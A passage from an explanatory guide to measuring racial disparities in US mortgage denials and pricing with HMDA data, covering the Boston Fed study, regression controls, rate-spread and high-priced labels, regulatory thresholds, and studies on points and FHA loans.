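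Lenders had made the same argument about the first application-level HMDA data, for 1990, which contained neither credit histories nor debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992). It asked local lenders for the financial, employment and property details of every Black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage in 1990, and of a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. Minority applicants did have more debt, higher LTVs and weaker credit histories on average. According to a Boston Fed summary (2020), accounting for the added information reduced the gap in denial rates from 18 percentage points to just over 8. Lenders denied 28 percent of the minority applicants, but would have denied only 20 percent of white applicants with the same characteristics.

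The 1992 version instead reports that minority applicants with the white group's characteristics would have been denied at a rate of 17 percent, compared with 11 percent for white applicants. This gap is 6 points rather than 8 largely because the white group had stronger applications and so fewer denials. The two versions imply similar odds ratios, about 1.7 in the 1992 version and 1.6 in the other.

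The study drew heavy criticism even before it appeared in the *American Economic Review* as Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996). The Wilson Quarterly's *Race and Real Estate* names David Horne of the FDIC among the critics who called it biased and methodologically flawed. Browne, in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, lists the main charges: the authors had left out variables, used the wrong model, worked with faulty data and ignored foreclosures. Data errors matter even if they are random, because controlling for a badly measured credit history removes only part of the true difference in credit, and the race coefficient picks up the rest. Browne replied that race still affected the odds of getting a mortgage after the authors made changes to address their strongest critics' concerns. Some critics also argued that default rates would explain the gap, and Tootell answered that objection separately.

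Bhutta and colleagues could measure the bias directly because their data included credit scores. They added controls in stages to a linear regression on more than 9 million applications. The table shows the percentage-point gap in denial rates relative to white applicants.

| Controls | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| County and month, income, loan amount, co-applicant, loan program and purpose | 8.4 | 3.5 |
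| The above and credit score | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| The above, LTV and DTI | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| The above and the lender | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The second row uses only the kind of information that HMDA data contained before 2018, which explains little of the gap for Black applicants. Adding credit scores removes another 3.4 points. Today's public file includes DTI and LTV but not credit scores. The paper does not report results for that combination, but the gap would probably be between 8.4 and 3.2 points. Controls can also widen a gap, as they do for Asian applicants. Asian applicants had higher incomes than white applicants on average, so the raw figures made their treatment look more equal than it was.

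The Markup's odds ratio of 1.8 is therefore probably too high, but the true figure may well be above 1. Lenders denied about 5 percent of applicants for conventional purchase loans within Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's size limits. For these loans, Bhutta and colleagues estimate a gap of 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants after controlling for credit scores. An odds ratio of 1.8 would raise a 5 percent chance of denial by 3.7 points. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and applicants' chances of denial vary widely around the average.

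### Controls that hide discrimination

Controlling for every variable in the file can remove part of the discrimination from the estimate, because discrimination may affect some of those variables.

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants with identical finances, and 200 in each group have a DTI above 45 percent. Loan officers help white applicants to document overtime pay and second jobs, but they don't bother for many Black applicants. The files of 200 more Black applicants therefore show too little income and a DTI above 45. The underwriters never look at race. They deny 30 percent of applicants with a recorded DTI above 45 and 5 percent of the rest:

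$$\text{Black: } 0.4 \times 30\% + 0.6 \times 5\% = 15\%$$

$$\text{white: } 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

The whole 5-point gap comes from unequal treatment, but a regression that controls for recorded DTI will estimate the gap as zero because denial rates are the same within each DTI bracket.

Bhutta and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing the incomes borrowers reported in a national survey with those lenders had recorded. Lenders were no more likely to understate the incomes of minority borrowers. But the survey covers only people who got a loan, so it leaves out applicants whose missing income led to a denial.

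Other controls carry similar risks:

- **The neighborhood.** The Markup controlled for the share of white residents in the property's census tract. If lenders avoid minority neighborhoods, that variable absorbs some of the effect. In the data of Bhutta and colleagues this mattered little: comparing applicants within the same tract lowered the gap for Black applicants only from 2.7 to 2.3 points.
- **The loan program.** Comparing applicants within each program misses steering toward FHA loans.
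- **The lender.** Comparing applicants at the same lender is right for judging that lender. It leaves out any harm from Black applicants ending up at stricter lenders.
- **The automated underwriting system's recommendation.** The software does not use race, but it relies on what the loan officer enters, including savings and income.

An analyst should control for factors that the lender could legitimately consider and that its own staff did not influence. For doubtful cases like DTI, it helps to compare the results with and without the control, as with missing values. If the gap is 6 points without DTI and 2 with it, the analyst should next investigate how the lender's staff calculated DTI.

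### Explaining the gap that remains

For their main estimates, Bhutta and colleagues used only applications that had gone through the automated underwriting system of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. This let them compare the lenders' decisions with the recommendations of software that does not use race. The table again gives gaps relative to white applicants, in percentage points.

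| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denials, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender denials, controlling for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender denials, all controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Negative software recommendations, all controls except the recommendation | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The last row checks for omitted variables. The software turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants with the same credit score, DTI, LTV and income. Since it was not given their race, the difference must come from something the researchers could not see, such as smaller savings. Lenders may have reacted to the same thing, so part of the 2-point gap for Black applicants may not be discrimination. The software turned down Hispanic and Asian applicants at almost the same rate as similar white applicants, so this explanation is much weaker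 for them.

The authors then ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with similar finances. Lenders that were stricter toward white applicants tended to have larger unexplained denial gaps for minority applicants. The gap for Black applicants was 0.7 percentage points among the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 among the strictest third. The authors conclude that strict lenders hold all applicants to tough standards on savings, paperwork and other unobserved factors, and that minority applicants fail to meet them more often. Stricter lenders' loans also went delinquent less often, even after controlling for credit score, DTI and LTV, which suggests that the strictness had a business purpose.

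But the pattern has another possible explanation. If every lender discriminated to the same degree, with an odds ratio of 1.3, the gap would be 0.9 points at a lender that denies 3 percent of white applicants and 3.7 points at one that denies 15 percent. A gap in percentage points will therefore tend to be larger at stricter lenders, even if unobserved finances play no role. The evidence from the software is more convincing, at least for Black applicants.

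For the unexplained denials, lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they could not verify. This might mean that minority applicants had more trouble with paperwork, or that loan officers gave them less help. In the same survey of borrowers, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork.

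Even the full 2-point gap is much smaller than the one in Boston. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and would have denied roughly 16 percent of white applicants with the same characteristics, compared with 28 and 20 percent in Boston in 1990. The implied odds ratio fell from about 1.6 to 1.15, so lower denial rates don't fully explain the smaller gap. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending law. That is plausible, but one metropolitan area in 1990 and a national sample from 2018 and 2019 differ in many other ways, including the spread of automated underwriting. The final version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in the *Journal of Finance*, also concludes that unequal treatment plays a smaller role in denials than earlier research suggested.

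Gaps at particular lenders can be large even when the national average is small. For each of the three minority groups, at least ten of the 100 largest lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 percentage points or more, though some of these estimates will be too high by chance.

### Reading the loan files

When the statistics flag a lender, examiners review individual files. Fairway Independent Mortgage, one of seven lenders that The Markup singled out, said that its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant gaps. Unlike outsiders, an examiner can check such a claim against the credit reports.

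The interagency examination manual directs examiners to marginal applications, those that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, because lenders have the most room for judgment there. Munnell and colleagues found that lenders in Boston approved about 97 percent of minority applicants with flawless credentials, but fewer than 20 percent of all borrowers had such credentials. For the rest, lenders seemed more willing to overlook a flaw if the applicant was white.

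Examiners therefore compare denied minority applicants with the weakest white applicants whom the lender approved. Suppose a lender denied a Black applicant with a credit score of 690, an LTV of 90 percent and a DTI of 47 percent, and gave DTI as the reason. It approved a white applicant with a score of 685, the same LTV and a DTI of 48. The examiner would want to know:

- whether the lender has a written DTI limit, and who approved the exception for the white applicant
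- whether the white applicant had a strength that the Black applicant lacked, such as large savings or a long record of paying a similar rent
- whether the loan officer asked both applicants about other income, and gave both the same time to send documents
- whether the reason given for the denial matches the facts in the file
- whether the same loan officer or underwriter handled several such pairs

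Among the denials in The Markup's data that carried a reason, lenders cited credit history for 33 percent of Black applicants and 21 percent of white applicants. That gap could reflect lower credit scores among Black applicants, but Bhutta and colleagues controlled closely for credit history and DTI and found that lenders still cited these reasons for many of the unexplained denials of Black applicants. They suggest more scrutiny of lenders that cite credit history more often for minority applicants than for white applicants with identical scores.

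One mismatched pair proves little, because careless underwriting produces inconsistent decisions about everyone. The examiner should also look for pairs in which the lender approved a Black applicant and denied a stronger white one. If 12 pairs favor white applicants and 11 favor Black applicants, the lender is probably just inconsistent, but inconsistency is not a good explanation for counts of 12 and 1.

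File review can also miss discrimination. Munnell and colleagues pointed out that most applications contain some flaw, so almost any denial will look legitimate when an examiner reads that file by itself. In their data, denied minority applicants had weaker finances on average than denied white applicants, which made the denials look even more justified. Most lenders also had too few minority applicants for a pattern to show in their files. The researchers could see the bias in Boston only after they combined applications from many lenders.

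## How a loan comes to be labeled high-priced

Applicants who get a loan may still pay different prices for it. HMDA data summarize the price in the rate spread, and researchers who need a yes-or-no outcome turn the spread into a high-priced label. *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models, Post-hoc Explanation* (Gill et al., 2020), for example, trains credit models to predict this label. A borrower's risk affects the label, but so do the size of the loan, insurance premiums and the way the government calculates the benchmark used for the spread.

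### From the interest rate to the label

Suppose the couple with the $280,000 loan borrow for 30 years at a fixed rate of 7.375 percent. This is the *note rate*, the one written in the contract, and it gives a monthly payment of $1,934. They also pay $6,100 in lender's fees and points (upfront interest, priced as a percentage of the loan). In effect they receive $273,900 but make the payments on a $280,000 loan. The APR is the interest rate at which those payments would repay the smaller amount:

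$$280{,}000 - 6{,}100 = \sum_{k=1}^{360} \frac{1{,}934}{(1 + \text{APR}/12)^k}$$

No formula gives the APR directly, so software tries different rates until the two sides match. Here the answer is 7.60 percent.

The fees in this calculation, called *finance charges*, include points, lender's fees and mortgage insurance, but not most appraisal and title costs. Some finance charges depend on the loan's risk. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac charges more for a riskier loan, the lender may pass the cost on to the borrower or absorb it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

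The next step is to find the right APOR. The CFPB publishes a new table of them each week, based on the average rates and points that lenders offer on eight types of low-risk first mortgage with an LTV of 80 percent or less. It then converts each average into APR. The CFPB's *Methodology for Determining Average Prime Offer Rates* works through an example from March 2023, which includes these four types:

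| Loan type | Average rate | Points | APOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year fixed | 6.54% | 1.21 | 6.66% |
| 20-year fixed | 6.29% | 0.87 | 6.40% |
| 15-year fixed | 5.98% | 1.21 | 6.17% |
| Adjustable, fixed for the first 5 years | 5.62% | 0.56 | 6.71% |

The adjustable loan has the lowest starting rate but the highest APOR, because its APR also includes the higher rates expected after year five. Comparing a loan with the APOR for the wrong loan type can therefore change its spread a lot.

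The lender picks the APOR using three facts:

- **Whether the rate is fixed or adjustable.**
- **The term.** For a fixed-rate loan this is the full length of the loan, and for an adjustable one it is the initial fixed period. A loan with an unlisted term gets the APOR of the nearest listed term, or the shorter one if it is exactly halfway between two.
- **The date on which the lender last set the rate before closing.** If the couple lock in a rate in March and the lender resets it in April, the April APOR applies.

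Rounding a loan's term can by itself determine whether the loan is labeled high-priced. In the March 2023 example, a 25-year loan is compared with the 20-year APOR of 6.40 percent, and a 26-year loan with the 30-year APOR of 6.66 percent. If both loans have an APR of 8.00 percent, the spread is 1.60 points for the 25-year loan and 1.34 points for the 26-year loan, so only the 25-year loan is labeled high-priced.

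The last two steps are a subtraction and a comparison with the cutoff. If the APOR for the couple's loan is 6.05 percent, then

$$\text{rate spread} = 7.60 - 6.05 = 1.55 \ge 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{label} = 1$$

If the APR were a tenth of a percentage point lower, the spread would be 1.45 and the label would be 0. The couple would have that APR if they paid about $3,400 in fees instead of $6,100, with the same note rate and monthly payment.

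Outsiders usually can't repeat this calculation because the public file omits the date the lender set the rate. They have to rely on the spread the lender reported.

### "Higher-priced" and "high-cost" in the law

Two legal terms in Regulation Z sound like the researcher's label, "high-priced." Regulation Z implements the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on disclosing credit costs.

A *higher-priced mortgage loan* is a closed-end loan on the borrower's main home whose APR exceeds the APOR by a set margin. The CFPB's *§ 1026.35 Requirements for higher-priced mortgage loans* gives three margins, including one for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Freddie Mac to buy. For most higher-priced first mortgages, the lender must set up an escrow account to pay the borrower's property taxes and insurance.

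A *high-cost mortgage* is much more expensive and much rarer, and its lender faces far stricter rules. For most first mortgages, the price test the CFPB (2013) adopted is a spread of more than 6.5 percentage points. A loan can also be high-cost because of its fees alone. In 2026, a loan of $27,592 or more is high-cost if its points and fees exceed 5 percent of the loan, according to the CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z) Annual Threshold Adjustments* (2025).

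| | Ordinary first mortgage | Jumbo first mortgage | Second mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-priced (law) | 1.5 points or more | 2.5 or more | 3.5 or more |
| High-cost (law, price test) | More than 6.5 | More than 6.5 | More than 8.5 |
| High-priced (researcher's label) | Usually 1.5 or more | Usually 1.5 or more | Usually 1.5 or more |

The researcher's label matches the legal definition of "higher-priced" only for ordinary first mortgages on main homes. A $1.5 million first mortgage with a spread of 1.8 points, a second mortgage with a spread of 2 points, and a vacation home loan with a spread of 1.6 points all get a label of 1 but are not legally higher-priced. None of the three terms means that the lender broke the law or that the borrower could have found a cheaper loan.

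### Small loans

Many of a lender's costs don't depend on loan size, so fees tend to be a larger share of a small loan. Suppose two borrowers each take a 30-year loan at 7 percent and pay a $3,000 finance charge when the average prime offer rate (APOR) is 6.00 percent.

| | $60,000 loan | $400,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| Finance charge as a share of the loan | 5.0% | 0.75% |
| APR | 7.52% | 7.07% |
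| Rate spread | 1.52 points | 1.07 points |
| Label | 1 | 0 |

Both borrowers have the same note rate and pay the same fee in dollars. Even if their credit scores, incomes and savings were identical, the first borrower's loan would still be labeled high-priced.

Regulators allow higher spreads on small loans when they define "qualified mortgages", which give lenders legal protection. These loans must meet several standards, including a limit on price. In 2026, a first mortgage of $137,958 or more generally needs a spread below 2.25 points to qualify. The limit rises to 3.5 points for loans from $82,775 up to that amount, and to 6.5 points for smaller loans. A label based on a single cutoff of 1.5 points does not adjust for loan size, so a model trained on it may partly learn to recognize small loans.

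### Manufactured homes

Manufactured homes are built in a factory and moved to their site. Loans on them are often small, and many cover the home but not the land under it. According to the Federal Reserve's *The 2013 Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data*, 68.7 percent of conventional first mortgages for buying a manufactured home in 2013 had spreads of at least 1.5 points, compared with 2.9 percent for site-built homes. More than half of these high-priced manufactured-home loans had spreads of 5 points or more.

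Loans for manufactured homes can make up much of a sample of high-priced loans. In 2013, they accounted for only 3 percent of the conventional first mortgages people took out to buy a home to live in, but 42 percent of those with a spread of at least 1.5 points. Their influence continues, since some of the largest lenders in the higher-priced market specialize in manufactured homes (Ivey, 2025, *Higher-Priced Lending Increases Slightly in 2024*).

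Part of the extra price probably reflects real risk, because a home without land can lose value quickly and may be hard to resell. That risk comes from the property rather than the borrower, so even a borrower with excellent credit who buys a manufactured home is likely to get a label of 1. APOR has no separate benchmark for such loans.

### Mortgage insurance on FHA loans

FHA borrowers pay an upfront premium and an annual premium for insurance that protects the lender if they default, and both count toward the APR. In 2023 the upfront premium was 1.75 percent of the loan, according to National Mortgage News' *How much borrowing costs soared in 2023*. Adding that to the balance of a 30-year loan at 7 percent raises the APR by about 0.17 percentage points.

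The annual premium can matter much more. From October 2010 to April 2013, the FHA raised the annual premium on a typical purchase loan in steps from 0.55 to 1.35 percent of the loan amount. In June 2013, it also began requiring most new borrowers to pay the premium for the life of the loan, rather than only until the loan fell to 78 percent of the home's value.

A simplified example shows why the second change had such a large effect. A borrower puts 3.5 percent down and takes a 30-year FHA loan at 4.00 percent. The annual premium is 1.35 percent of the remaining balance, there are no other fees, and the APOR is 3.80 percent.

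- **If the premium lasts for the life of the loan,** it works just like extra interest. The APR is 4.00 + 1.35, or 5.35 percent, and the spread is 1.55 points.
- **If the premium stops at 78 percent,** the borrower pays it for about nine years. The APR is about 4.82 percent, and the spread is 1.02 points.

In both cases, the borrower makes the same payments for the first nine years, and many borrowers sell or refinance before those years end. But the label is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

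The actual data show a similar jump, from about 5 percent of FHA purchase loans over the cutoff in early 2013 to about 40 percent after May, according to the Federal Reserve. More than three-quarters of that year's high-priced FHA purchase loans were less than half a percentage point over the cutoff. In 2014 the share was about 45 percent, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *2014 HMDA Data Show Huge Chunk of Higher-Priced FHA Loans*. The FHA cut the annual premium in 2015 and again in 2023, which lowers the spread on newer loans.

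The 2013 change also widened the racial gap in the label, because Black and Hispanic borrowers use FHA loans more than white borrowers do. Between 2012 and 2013, the share of purchase loans over the cutoff rose from 5.3 to 14.2 percent for Black borrowers and from 2.9 to 6.1 percent for non-Hispanic white borrowers. The gap grew from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points in one year. Among conventional loans, it shrank from 3.5 to 3.2 points. Most of the overall change came from the FHA, a federal insurance program, but an analyst who saw only the overall figures might conclude that lenders had begun to treat Black borrowers much worse.

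### Fast-moving market rates

APOR also lags behind the market. The CFPB normally gets its survey data on a Thursday and posts the new table on Friday. That table applies for a week, starting the following Monday. If a lender sets a loan's rate on a Friday, the rate is therefore compared with averages based on data the CFPB received eight days earlier.

If market rates rise by 0.25 points during those eight days, the spread on a new loan rises by about the same amount. A loan that would have had a spread of 1.30 points if rates had held steady has one of 1.55 and gets the high-priced label. When rates fall, the lag reduces spreads, and some expensive loans don't get the label. If the survey data arrive late, the CFPB republishes the previous week's table, which adds another week to the lag.

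This effect is probably small in most weeks. It matters more when a sample has many loans near the cutoff, or when a study compares two groups that borrowed at different times of the year.

### Breaks in the series

A label based on rate spread means different things in different years, because the government has changed both the benchmark and the reporting rules.

| Period | Benchmark | Spreads that lenders reported |
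|---|---|---|
| 2004 to September 2009 | Treasury securities with a comparable term | Only above 3 points (first mortgages) or 5 points (second mortgages) |
| October 2009 to 2017 | APOR, mainly from a Freddie Mac survey | Only from 1.5 points (first) or 3.5 points (second) |
| 2018 to April 2023 | Same | All, apart from exempt lenders and loans |
| Since April 24, 2023 | APOR, from ICE Mortgage Technology data | Same |

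The old rule for labeling a loan high-priced compared the loan's price with the yield on a Treasury security of about the same length. But lenders often base the price of a 30-year mortgage on the yields of securities lasting 10 years or less, because most borrowers sell or refinance long before 30 years are up. When shorter-term yields were low relative to longer-term ones, as in 2004, mortgage rates looked low against the Treasury benchmark and fewer loans crossed the cutoff. During the 2008 financial crisis, investors rushed to buy Treasury securities, which pushed their yields down and made ordinary mortgages look expensive.

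The Federal Reserve calculated that in 2004 a 30-year fixed-rate loan counted as higher-priced if its APR was at least about 2.2 percentage points above the average prime offer rate (APOR). At times in late 2008, 1 percentage point was enough.

To compare the years fairly, the Federal Reserve's economists used confidential dates to estimate each loan's spread over APOR and applied a cutoff of 2.5 points to every year. The reported share of higher-priced purchase loans fell from 23.2 percent in 2006 to 7.1 percent in 2013, while the adjusted share fell from 17.1 to 0.7 percent. The adjustment treats every loan from before the change as a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, which probably understates the 2004 figure, since adjustable loans were common then. The adjusted figures still suggest that expensive lending almost disappeared after the crisis, which isn't apparent from the reported figures.

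The Dodd-Frank Act required lenders to report the rate spread for all loans, according to the CFPB, and they began doing so with 2018 data. Before then, a blank spread on a new first mortgage usually meant that the loan was below the cutoff, so analysts could give every loan with a spread a label of 1 (high-priced). The same code would label nearly every loan in later data high-priced. Treating blanks as 0 is also wrong for later years, because some blanks come from exempt lenders.

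A second mortgage with a spread of 2 points has a blank spread field in the 2017 file and a 2 in the 2018 file. An analyst who uses a 1.5-point cutoff for every loan will therefore see a false surge in high-priced second mortgages in 2018.

Until 2023 the CFPB took most of its data for the average prime offer rate (APOR) from Freddie Mac's weekly survey, which covered 30-year and 15-year fixed loans and one type of adjustable loan. Freddie Mac then decided to stop publishing points, fees and adjustable rates. The CFPB's *Notice of Availability of Revised Methodology for Determining Average Prime Offer Rates* (2023) explains that the agency switched to data from ICE Mortgage Technology, which it described as a temporary alternative, and expanded the surveyed loan types to eight.

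This break probably matters little for 30-year loans, which both sources cover directly, but it may matter more for less common terms. Under the nearest-term rule, a 20-year loan would have been compared with the 15-year APOR when the survey had no 20-year rate. In the CFPB's example, the 20-year figure is 0.23 percentage points higher, so the change would have reduced the loan's spread by that amount. A study that covers 2023 should check whether its results change when it leaves out the months before or after the switch. Only someone with the confidential dates can do this exactly.

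The CFPB moved the APOR tables in January 2026 and removed the old web addresses, according to RegReport's *CFPB ends silence; provides ‘tips, reminders’ for 2026 HMDA filings*. Code that downloads the tables automatically may need updating.

### Shares by loan type and race

The Federal Reserve's figures for 2013 show how much the share of high-priced loans varies with loan type and cutoff. They cover first mortgages for buying a site-built home to live in. "Government-backed" means FHA loans and those guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs or the Agriculture Department.

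| Borrowers | Conventional, 1.5-point cutoff | Government-backed, 1.5-point cutoff | All loans, 1.5-point cutoff | All loans, 2.5-point cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.1% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Black | 6.1% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 1.1% |
| Hispanic white | 7.3% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 2.9% | 12.0% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| All | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.1% | 0.7% |

The overall gap between Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, 8.1 percentage points, is larger than the gap within either type of loan. Almost 71 percent of Black buyers had a government-backed loan, and those loans exceeded the 1.5-point cutoff far more often. With a cutoff of 2.5 points, the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. Black borrowers were still more likely to exceed that cutoff, but very few borrowers of any race did.

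These figures are too old to describe the market today, especially for FHA loans, whose premiums are now lower. More recently, Ivey reports that higher-priced lending rose slightly in 2024, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Priced Originations* (2026) ranks the states for 2025. The 2025 ranking leaves out government loans and loans that lenders sold directly to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so its shares don't apply to the whole market.

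An analyst can calculate current high-priced shares by race from the 2025 snapshot. After applying the usual filters, the analyst keeps loans that the lender made (action code 1), sets aside those with no reported spread, and counts the loans set aside in each group. Each group's share is the number of loans with a spread of at least 1.5 points divided by the number with any reported spread. Calculating the shares separately for conventional, FHA and other government-backed loans keeps insurance premiums from distorting the comparison. Repeating the calculation at 1.25, 1.75 and 2.5 points will show whether a gap depends on a cluster of loans near 1.5 points.

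## Testing whether borrowers were charged unequally

A lender can approve Black and white applicants at equal rates and still charge them different prices, so pricing needs a separate test. That test covers fewer people because only those who got a loan have a price to compare.

Earlier denials affect who is left in the sample. Suppose a lender approves white applicants with credit scores down to 650 but denies Black applicants with scores below 700. Its Black borrowers will have better credit on average than its white borrowers. They may also pay a lower average rate, even if each of them pays more than a white borrower with the same score. Controlling for credit scores solves this problem, but the lender may also have demanded more of Black applicants in ways the data don't show.

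A mortgage also has more than one price. Borrowers can pay points upfront to get a lower interest rate, or accept a higher rate in return for a *lender credit*, which is money toward their closing costs.

### How two interest rates can cost the same

Suppose two borrowers each take a 30-year, $200,000 loan from the same lender on the same day. One pays no points and the other pays one point, or 1 percent of the loan. Neither pays other fees.

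| | No points | One point |
|---|---|---|
| Paid upfront | $0 | $2,000 |
| Interest rate | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| Monthly payment | $1,331 | $1,297 |
| APR | 7.00% | 6.85% |

The higher rate costs about $500 a year in extra interest at first, so after four years the two borrowers have paid about the same overall. The borrower who paid no points is about $1,000 ahead if both sell their houses after two years, but about $10,000 behind if both keep their loans for 30 years.

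The APR calculation assumes that both borrowers keep their loans for the full 30 years, so it makes the loan without points look more expensive, even though that loan is cheaper for someone who expects to move in three years. If the APOR is 5.40 percent, the rate spreads are 1.60 and 1.45 points, and only the loan without points gets the high-priced label.

### Choosing a measure of price

| Outcome | What it captures | What it misses |
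|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | The cost of the loan over time | Points, lender credits and fees |
| Total loan costs | Upfront charges, including points | The interest rate and lender credits |
| Rate spread | The rate, most fees and mortgage insurance, compared with the market | How long the borrower will keep the loan |
| High-priced label | Whether the spread reaches the cutoff | How far above or below the cutoff it is |

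The label discards most of the information in the spread. If a lender gives every white borrower a spread of 0.60 points and every Black borrower a spread of 1.00, no loan reaches 1.5 points, so the label is 0 for both groups. If the spreads are instead 1.48 and 1.52, the label is 0 for every white borrower and 1 for every Black borrower, although the difference in price is only a tenth as large.

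Using the label also makes real gaps harder to detect. Suppose spreads follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the averages differ slightly. If a share $p$ of loans is high-priced, a test on the label needs about

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(c)^2}$$

times as many loans as a test on the spread to be equally reliable. Here $c$ is the cutoff's distance above the average in standard deviations, and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If 5 percent of loans are high-priced, $c$ is 1.645, $\varphi(c)$ is 0.103, and the ratio is about 4.5. A lender with 1,000 loans would need about 4,500 for the label to work as well as the spread. Real spreads don't follow a bell curve exactly, so this is a rough guide.

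### Setting up a price regression

A price regression works like a denial regression, but the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no. One version is

$$\text{rate}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Black}_i + \lambda\,\text{points}_i + \gamma_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \gamma_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\text{points}_i$ is the points the borrower paid minus any lender credit, as a percentage of the loan, and the $x$ terms are controls such as LTV and credit score. The coefficient $\lambda$ should be negative, since points buy a lower rate. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra interest rate that a Black borrower pays compared with a similar white borrower who paid the same points.

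Without data on points, $\beta$ is hard to interpret, because borrowers can take a higher rate to save cash at closing. Ghoba and Colaner also compared interest rates within their matched pairs, but they had no data on points, so such choices could explain some of the gap they found.

Since 2018 the public HMDA file has had columns for points, lender credits and total loan costs, and an analyst can run this regression on the 2025 snapshot. A few features of the data can cause mistakes:

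- A blank in the points or credits column usually means the borrower paid or received none. Deleting those rows would remove a large share of ordinary loans.
- Total loan costs already include points, so adding the two columns counts points twice.
- Market rates move during the year, so the interest rate is a noisy outcome. The rate spread largely corrects for this.

Holding points constant can also hide discrimination. If loan officers offer white borrowers a full range of options but show Black borrowers only the high-rate ones, each Black borrower may still get a fair rate for the points paid. The regression will then show no disparity. A separate regression with points as the outcome can help detect this, as can checking the loan files for what the lender offered.

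### Comparing loans with the same credit risk

A price gap may reflect risk that the researcher couldn't see. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by studying loans on which the lender bears little of the risk. It matches HMDA records, which give the borrower's race, with loan servicing data, which have more detail on the loan.

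When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a mortgage, it takes on the risk of default. It charges the lender for this according to a published grid of credit score and LTV ranges. Two borrowers with scores of 725 and 735 and LTVs of 78 and 80 percent fall in the same cell, so the guarantee costs the lender the same for both. If the lender charges one of them a higher rate, default risk does not justify the difference. The study therefore compares borrowers within cells.

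"Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighborhoods with many minority residents. This was true of both FHA loans and loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guaranteed. The paper estimated that the higher rates cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

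The gaps for individual borrowers are small. Researchers usually report them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The 2019 draft of the paper estimated a gap of 7.9 basis points for purchase loans and 3.6 for refinancings. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $158 a year in interest.

In the 2022 version, "FinTech" lenders, which take applications online, had gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guaranteed. FinTech lenders had smaller gaps only on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and FHA refinancings from 2018 and 2019. These results replace the draft's estimate that the gap was about 40 percent lower at FinTech lenders. Removing the loan officer evidently doesn't guarantee equal prices. For example, an algorithm could charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, without using race.

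Lenders still bear some risk under the grid. A lender that keeps the right to collect the payments loses income if the borrower refinances early, and it may have to buy back a loan with faulty paperwork. But these risks are much smaller than the risk of default. The larger dispute is over points.

### Accounting for points on FHA loans

In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) argue that a gap in interest rates is weak evidence of discrimination unless the researcher also has data on discount points. They studied FHA home-purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. Federal insurance covers these loans in full, so lenders again bear little credit risk.

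No single source had all the data the researchers needed. They took interest rates and borrowers' finances from FHA records, race and the lender's identity from HMDA, and points from Optimal Blue, a software platform on which lenders lock in rates. They matched about 158,000 loans across all three sources. The table shows the gaps relative to non-Hispanic white borrowers at the same lender, after controlling for credit score, income, county, week and a few other characteristics.

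| Borrowers | Interest rate | Points paid, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.1 basis points higher | 0.083% lower |
| Hispanic | 2.3 basis points higher | 0.050% lower |
| Asian | 2.1 basis points lower | 0.066% higher |

Each group that paid a higher rate paid less upfront, and vice versa. Most FHA borrowers receive credits instead of paying points, so paying less upfront often means receiving a larger credit.

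These averages don't prove that the trade was fair. On a $200,000 loan, Black borrowers saved about $166 upfront and paid about $62 a year in extra interest, so those who kept the loan for more than about three years lost money. Bhutta and Hizmo found stronger evidence of fairness when they sorted the loans into ten groups by interest rate. Black, Hispanic and white borrowers with the same rate paid almost identical points. Lenders therefore seem to have offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but minority borrowers more often ended up with a high rate and low upfront costs.

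When the test was repeated at each of the 100 largest lenders, the gap in points between Black and white borrowers with the same rate was under $250 on a typical loan at 85 of them. The gap was between $500 and $900 at three lenders, but a few others had large gaps in the other direction, so some of these results are probably due to chance. Fees also showed no significant racial gap after controls.

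The same data show that the high-priced label can be very misleading. Among FHA loans from 2014, Black borrowers were 9.4 percentage points more likely than white borrowers to have a high-priced loan, and still 3.7 points more likely after controls. But thousands of loans had spreads near the cutoff that year because of FHA insurance premiums. Bhutta and Hizmo calculated that lowering Black borrowers' APRs by 3.6 basis points would cut their high-priced share by about 4 percentage points. A slight difference in how borrowers split their costs between rate and points could therefore produce the entire gap that remains after controls. Many lenders also leave credits out of the APR, so it reflects a borrower's higher rate but not the cash received in return.

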